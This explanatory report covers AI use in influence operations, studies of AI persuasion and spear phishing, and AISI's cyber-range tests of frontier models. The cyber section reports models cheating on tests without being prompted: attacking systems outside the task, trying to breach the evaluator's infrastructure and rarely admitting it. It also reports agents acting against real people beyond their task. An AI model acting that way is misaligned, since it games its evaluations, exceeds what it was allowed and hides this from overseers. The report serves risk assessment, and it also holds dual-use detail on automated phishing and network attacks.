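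### What determined the audience

In one Russian operation, a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts on X. One tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827. Both came from the same model and prompt, so the writing is unlikely to explain such a large gap. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

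Posting more did not make up for a lack of followers. The Chinese law-enforcement user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China's US disinformation campaigns* similarly calls the impact of China's campaigns as a whole "limited to date", but warns that it could grow.

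The three operations in the table that reached Category Four all used established media. One had its own radio station, created by the Russian mercenary company Wagner, and the other two got articles onto regular news sites. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an Iranian operation also did this, using seven invented Western journalists and getting nearly 100 articles accepted by small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Darren Linvill, one of Wack's co-authors, as saying the articles read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

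AI plausibly helps influence operations more with articles that need an editor's approval than with social media posts. An editor may reject a clumsy article, so fluent English can help it reach readers, but a tweet from an account without followers goes unread even if it is well written.

Influence operations can also borrow real people's names for the same purpose. The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed alongside the Iranian one ran a supposed Latin American think tank through people who did not know they were working for Russians. The International Burke Institute listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reached one listed author who had not known the site was using her name. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank. ChatGPT wrote only promotional posts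 for it, so most of the deception did not depend on OpenAI's models.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce articles and helped spread invented claims about President Maia Sandu. Several outlets repeated the same stories, so they seemed to confirm one another. The one post Anthropic could match exactly had about 2,000 views. The Kenyan campaign, preparing for a 2027 election, reached nobody outside its network.

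According to people familiar with US intelligence cited in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), Russia was the most active foreign power online ahead of the US midterms of 3 November 2026, and China and Iran were also active. Officials worried that these countries would use AI to plan whole campaigns, but in mid-October it was unclear whether they were doing so. *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reported that Kremlin-backed groups were renewing tactics from earlier elections. The Chinese campaign about data centres, a live issue in the midterms, had ended in Category One.

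The most notable incident began on 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas, when a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports. People who distrust a stranger's video might believe the same claim from a chatbot.

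In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading AI tools and found that they repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. The figure comes from an audit, and ordinary users may seldom ask about such claims. Ahmed writes that chatbots consistently pushed back against familiar election conspiracy theories in tests by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, between February and August 2026. A newly invented scandal may be harder for them because nobody has yet published a rebuttal for them to find.

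Much of the AI content came from Americans themselves. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. Making and running such ads doesn't require an AI agent. Advertisers pay for their audience, which most of the covert campaigns lacked, so a misleading ad could easily reach more voters than a network of fake accounts.

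### Why the record is incomplete

An AI company sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic often catches operations while they are still preparing material, but it can't see what they do with the material elsewhere. Operators also switch between companies, and Anthropic found the Kenyan campaign through a tip from OpenAI. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. Weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports mentioned experiments with locally run Chinese models, which leave no record with OpenAI or Anthropic.

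The best-hidden campaigns are the most likely to be missing from the public record. The Burke Institute's operators were exposed because they used ChatGPT, and careless editing revealed DCWeekly's method. A more careful group with its own model might avoid both mistakes. Governments may also be putting less effort into finding these campaigns. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence.

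We therefore can't estimate how common agents are from the two agent cases out of 22. Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and novel, which should favour advanced automation, but agents running on private models would not appear at all. The companies also stand to benefit from what they publish. Reports of early disruption make their safeguards look good, and one of the Chinese campaigns OpenAI exposed opposed the construction of data centres, which OpenAI's business depends on.

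The operations reached few people partly because of enforcement. Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience, and the Chinese user said platforms removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. The same operators might reach more people on a platform that reacts slowly.

Engagement is also a weak guide to belief. Fake accounts can supply the views, as they did on the Malaysian platform, and real users may share a story to mock it. Engagement can also understate the effect of a campaign with few targets. According to the Chinese status reports, some dissidents posted less or gave up entirely after harassment, which counting likes would not reveal. To learn whether propaganda changes what readers think, researchers have to ask them, as Wack and colleagues did.

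## Does AI persuade and deceive people better than human operators do?

When researchers pay people to chat with an AI model about politics, the best models now change opinions more than professional canvassers or champion debaters do. AI-written phishing emails cost a few cents each and have drawn about as many clicks as emails written by human experts. It is less clear how much the persuasion results would help a propagandist. In a 2026 experiment, a chatbot that argued covertly during eight weeks of everyday use had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

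### Articles and short messages

Early experiments tested text that people read without replying. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, showed Americans either news articles by foreign propagandists or articles generated by GPT-3, an early LLM. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive. They were even more persuasive when someone fluent in English edited the instructions or picked the best outputs, and in some conditions this made them as persuasive as the propagandists' articles. Wack and colleagues found a similar result when they compared a Russian site's articles from before and after its switch to AI.

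An LLM can also tailor a message to each reader, but this has helped less than many people expected. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 use data about each participant to write them a political message in real time. The tailored messages were persuasive, but not measurably more so than GPT-4's generic ones.

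*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Huang and Wang, who pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. They found that AI and human communicators did not differ in how much they changed people's attitudes or behaviour, though AI was worse at changing people's intentions. On this evidence, a propagandist who replaces human writers with AI would mainly save money rather than persuade people better.

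### Conversations

In a conversation, a persuader can respond to the other person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLMs persuade people in conversation, using 76,977 UK adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

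The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. The newer experiments were large enough to detect differences of a few points.

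| Change to the model or its instructions | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies that a second model predicted would persuade (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The method in the second row matters most for misuse. It raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore do without a leading company's model, but would need suitable data. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the second model on more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured how much the participant's opinion changed.

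Models persuaded best when they made many checkable claims, but the settings that encouraged this also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

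The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. Telling one model to make up information lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to move. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, mostly among people who had opposed that candidate. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, perhaps because people had weaker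 opinions about it. Models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, although their instructions were to stick to facts.

Propagandists may care more about what people do than what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). In the second of two studies, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Instructing the models to use facts worked well for changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies tested. The gains came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Studies that measure only opinions may therefore underestimate how well AI can mobilise sympathisers.

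### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could do as well by having humans and AI models argue for the same positions in text chats. The study used the same 100-point scale, and its control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
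|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at key points in their earlier conversations.

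AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims each group made also predicted how persuasive it was. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and whether they thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

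This matters for covert operations because a fake persona that writes 300 words in a second won't pass for a person. The agent would have to write at roughly human speed, and would then lose its lead over the best debaters. But influence operations don't usually employ champion debaters, and the slowed-down AI still moved opinions by almost 10 points, about twice as much as random laypeople did in an earlier round of the same research.

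Disguising an AI as a human may also make it less persuasive. In studies described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an LLM argued against people's opinions on matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought it was human, because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. People may react differently when the subject is politics.

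AI also did better at raising money. In the last experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 18 canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising funds for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. Linch argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that such small sums may be weak evidence about real donations.

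Linch reports that undisclosed AI accounts run by University of Zurich researchers on a Reddit forum ranked in the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. They did this partly by lying, and one posed as a rape victim. Laboratory studies can't ethically test such lies, so they may understate what a dishonest agent could do. However, people come to this forum to have their opinions challenged, and the researchers abandoned the study after a backlash. Partly because few effects are visible in the world, Linch guesses that AI is overall more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional.

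### Spear phishing

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give away information. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to the target. Persuasion experiments are a poor guide to spear phishing because the attacker may need only one careless click rather than a change of mind.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people recruited around universities, who expected marketing emails. The share who clicked the link was 12% for an adapted piece of ordinary spam, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

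In the automated system, an agent built on GPT-4o searched the web for each participant's projects and colleagues, using the affiliation and field they had given. It found accurate and useful information on 88% of the targets. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote the email.

The tie between AI and human experts is weak evidence that they are equally good. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 27 percentage points. The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, which advertised research jobs in many fields, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. Researching each person didn't bring visibly more clicks, perhaps because students and researchers are all plausible candidates for such jobs. Heiding and colleagues expect a single email to work less well on a larger and more varied group.

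The difference in cost is much clearer. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took the team 34 minutes on average, while the AI did both for about four cents. At a wage of $30 an hour, the manual work would cost $17, over 400 times as much. Most of the saving requires an agent, because research took 23 of the 34 minutes. A chat assistant that only wrote the email would have saved less than a third of the time.

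The same team's journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates, so it does not count as a replication. The main new evidence is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 7,700 participants. Its system started with just an email address, searched the web for information about the owner and wrote a tailored message. The tailored emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each, according to the security company Phishing Tackle. That comparison shows that automated tailoring works on a large scale, but it does not show how it compares with tailoring by a skilled human.

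Other recent studies did not measure clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), the AI wrote messages using only details that the researchers supplied, and participants reported whether they would click. The system in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used public social-media data. To avoid deceiving real targets, the researchers asked participants to rate how suspicious the emails looked. People rating emails for a study probably read them more carefully than people clearing their inboxes.

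### The demand-side objection

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because misinformation was already plentiful. Anyone could easily invent a false story, and most such stories go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little misinformation. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, typically because they are strongly partisan or distrust institutions, and they can already find as much as they want. Since people's attention is limited, producing more misinformation won't attract many more readers.

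Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better or more personal content would change much. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved misinformation. AI can help journalists too, and reliable content is far more common, so for misinformation to gain more overall, AI would have to increase its appeal by 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content. Tailoring a message doesn't make it cheaper to deliver, and delivery is the main constraint. They rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and accept that the effects could be larger elsewhere.

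Events since then have largely supported them. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that the large effects people had predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts that AI is extremely persuasive in experiments but finds no evidence of this in the real world. Many of the operations that AI companies have exposed also had tiny audiences. But researchers can't easily see private conversations, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence about them than about mass posting.

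One reply to the objection also rests on private conversations. Even if false stories were plentiful, few people had time to talk to each reader. In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier mention chatbots that could form relationships with many people and then feed them misinformation, but they set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". By 2026, an agent posing as an Iranian activist had done something close to this by holding live conversations with the activist's contacts. They already knew the activist, so the agent didn't have to win their attention as a stranger would.

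In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Simon accepts that AI can change minds in conversation but thinks getting someone's attention is the hard part.

Another reply is that a swarm of fake accounts can create a false impression of consensus by commenting where people are already reading, so nobody has to seek out misinformation or follow a long argument. People still have to see the comments, however, and nobody has tested this claim on a real platform.

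The objection hardly applies to phishing, because a phishing email goes to an inbox its target already checks and the attacker doesn't need a large audience.

### From message to belief

Participants in an experiment see the message because researchers pay them to. A real campaign loses part of the effect at each step between sending a message and changing a belief:

lasting change = reach × attention × effect per exposure × persistence − change that would have happened anyway

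Reach is the share of the intended audience that comes across the message, and attention is the share of those people who engage with it. Persistence is the share of the effect that remains when it matters, such as on election day.

Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with AI. If a campaign reached 100,000 people in an electorate of a million and the same share agreed to talk, it would have about 900 conversations. If each conversation moved the person by 12.9 points, as AI did in one set of experiments, the average opinion in the electorate would move by about 0.01 points. The reach is hypothetical, and the real share could be higher because fake accounts don't ask permission before bringing up politics. But a campaign with so few conversations would gain far more from finding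 more people to talk to than from using a slightly more persuasive model.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much of AI's persuasive effect remains in everyday use. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

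The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations and the eight weeks of covert persuasion by 0.034. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

Limited reach explains part of the gap. Velez and colleagues chose basic income, which fits easily into conversations about work and money, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the app, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. Other political subjects came up even less. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for September 2026, in which about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

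Using the covert chatbot raised the chance of encountering the intended argument by 51 percentage points. To estimate the effect on the people it reached, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by that share:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

Even when people saw the covert argument, it had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. It contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and users had come to talk about something else. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the subject saw the argument 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more than the others' did.

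Some of the effect had probably faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before it, the estimated effect was twice as large, at 0.14, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even the effects of full-length conversations fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third did in Lin and colleagues' election study. Five to ten months after Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

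A chatbot could argue more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Users rated even the restrained version in the experiment by Velez and colleagues as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The experiment tested what a chatbot company could do in secret. Fake accounts on social media, by contrast, can raise a subject themselves or look for people already discussing it, but they don't have users who come back every day for help with other things.

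Finally, people would still have heard other arguments without the campaign. If an AI conversation replaces one with a human persuader, the uplift is only the difference between their effects, which was 5.6 points at first and 1.5 points months later in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. AI can also hold many more conversations for the same money, but a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 by traditional methods. This saves a campaign between a quarter and a half of the cost, far less than an attacker saves by automating phishing emails.

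## How much of a cyberattack can agents carry out alone in tests?

In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network. The model took control of the network in all 12 of its attempts, with no human help and at a median cost of $168. Security specialists had designed the network to be hard to attack, but nobody was defending it during the test. Nine months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described agents that lost track of what they were doing during long attacks. AISI's results from 2026 show that this weakness faded quickly in the best models.

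### Short tasks and cyber ranges

AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023 and has made its tests harder as the models improved, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute now uses two kinds of test.

The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag task, a short exercise in finding a hidden string. AISI's suite had 95 of these tasks in spring 2026 and later 96. Each one tests a particular skill, such as analysing malicious software or attacking weak encryption. AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown for the 70 tasks it uses to compare newer models with older ones:

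| Level | Typical human solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little experience of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that no model could solve any expert tasks before April 2025. About a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of them on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Two slightly older models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored about 50%. GPT-5.5 also solved 99% of the practitioner tasks, so those can no longer show which leading model is better.

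In a long attack, an agent also has to choose a route, use what it found on one machine to get into the next, and recover when something fails. AISI tests these skills with cyber ranges.

However, AISI's earlier ranges don't cover a complete attack chain. They start after the attacker has gained some access to the network, so an agent doesn't have to get in first, for example by sending a deceptive e-mail.

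### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts without any passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has only seven steps, but its target is an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery.

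| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview (May 2026) | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones" and GPT-5.5 was the second. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per model, differences of one or two successes mean little, and even the improvement from three to six could be chance. The fact that no model had completed the range before April is more informative.

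A modest gain in reliability can make an agent much more likely to finish, so the jump from no successes to several doesn't require an equally sudden jump in skill. Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and that an agent could never repair a mistake. If it got each step right with probability p, it would complete the range with probability p³². An agent that got each step right 96.3% of the time would complete 30% of its attempts, and one that did so 98.4% of the time would complete 60%. The calculation is simplified, since real agents can recover from some mistakes and some steps are much harder than others.

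Agents also got further when they could use more tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average. The Decoder reports that their performance was still improving when they reached the limit, so the scores depend partly on the limit AISI chose.

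The early failures on "Cooling Tower" are weak evidence of whether the models could attack industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both got stuck on the office computers that an attacker has to pass through first, and never reached the control system.

Neither range had active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for actions likely to set off an alarm. The results show agents could take over small, poorly defended networks once they had a way in. Many real organisations have networks like that, but a bank or a government ministry would normally have people and software watching for intruders.

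AISI also estimates how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* reports that AISI put the doubling time at eight months in late 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. If the doubling time is D months, the length grows over a year by a factor of

2^(12/D)

which is 2.8 for the older estimate and 5.9 for the newer one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the newer estimate predicted. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks, as measured by the evaluation group METR. That fits AISI's view that hacking ability is largely a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a company could produce a model that is good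 at hacking without trying to.

### Was Mythos overhyped?

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it considered the model too dangerous to release more widely. Sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating the danger. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe.

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI compiled all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. It wrote that the Mythos models were a massive leap forward if Anthropic's statements were true. By then Anthropic had released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which did only modestly better on cyber benchmarks. In AISI's tests, which don't depend on Anthropic's statements, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones" but was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5.

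The sceptics' comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence that other companies were close behind than that Mythos was overhyped. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence about capability, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and criminals may take months to make full use of a new tool.

### Cheating on the tests

A high score is misleading if the model didn't solve the task in the way the test requires. AISI looked for this in its capture-the-flag tasks, which have clear rules and an intended solution, and found that all five models it examined sometimes cheated. Nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

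| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Here "cheating" means using shortcuts or breaking the rules, and AISI doesn't assume the model intended to deceive anyone. Common examples were looking for solutions online, attacking systems outside the test and trying to extract answers from the evaluation software. In one case, a configuration error made a task impossible, and the model tried to get into AISI's own infrastructure. AISI thinks this might have worked if its security had been weaker.

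The rates are minimums because the AI system that checked the runs may have missed some cases. Asking the models was not a reliable check either, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning often didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cheating cases, and Opus 4.7 produced no visible reasoning in 87% of its cases.

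The detected cheating could have inflated GPT-5.4's overall score by at most about 14 points, and only if AISI had counted every cheating run as a success and all of those runs would otherwise have failed. The distortion could be larger on the expert tasks alone if models cheat more when a task is hard. But cheating on this scale can't explain why models went from solving no expert tasks to solving about 70% of them.

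Cheating complicates estimates of the danger from misuse. It makes a score a worse measure of the skill the task was meant to test. But an agent that looks for unguarded shortcuts may be more useful to a criminal, who has no reason to care whether it used the intended route. An agent that breaks its operator's rules is also harder to control, which could cause trouble for the criminal.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people outside the tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring the tests in real time. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

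### Zero Energy

Once models could complete both older ranges, AISI needed a harder one. It spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, helped review the design.

Two changes made the range harder. Zero Energy had much stronger protection than "The Last Ones". *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists separate zones for office work, network management and research, a dedicated computer for administrators, protected internal traffic and security software on individual machines. AISI also didn't plant a route to the target. In the older ranges, the designers had planted a series of weaknesses that led to the target, so they knew a solution existed.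 If every model had failed on Zero Energy, AISI could not have told whether the models were not capable enough or the network had no usable weakness.

The models began without login details. Their instructions gave them a single objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone, and they had to work out everything else themselves. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

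| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The medians are a better guide to a typical run than the figures in many headlines, which came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run (5 hours 18 minutes and about $50). AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts.

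AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results as evidence of a rapid advance since April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also describes AISI as caught off guard by the speed of progress.

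Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. A vulnerability scanner poses little threat to a defender who has fixed every known weakness, but an agent that does its own research could find an unknown one.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of reliability on this network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate had been 78%, it would have had only a 5% chance of succeeding every time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But all 12 runs attacked the same network, and a model that can find a weakness there once may find it repeatedly. The runs therefore don't measure what share of other well-protected networks the model could break into, which matters more to an attacker with a list of companies to target.

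The results don't show how the models compare with people either. Some coverage contrasted the five months AISI spent building the range with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed to solve it, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI also didn't measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

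### What the models did not have to face

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards. An attacker therefore can't get the same results just by spending $168 on the public version.

The range also had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts or cut off machines that the models had taken over, though automated software could block some actions. Defenders at a real company would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

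Other tests suggest that avoiding detection is still a weak point. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of short challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these average success rates:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
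| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at evasion, even though it solved every completed run of the Zero Energy range, where the older model always failed. A test with active defenders might therefore show much less progress. Still, an agent that escapes notice half the time could be good enough for a criminal who attacks many companies and doesn't mind if some attacks fail.

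A configuration error also made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended, because it let the models reach internal systems from the start. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began with an attacker's foothold. The runs are therefore better evidence about what the models can do inside a protected network than about whether they can get into one from the internet. The error matters less for the comparison with "The Last Ones", since AISI designed that range to start from a foothold. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

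Several smaller differences from real networks also affect the result. The machines lacked recent security updates, and AISI had turned off some built-in Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. Both probably helped the models. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search through but also fewer ways in and no employees to trick.

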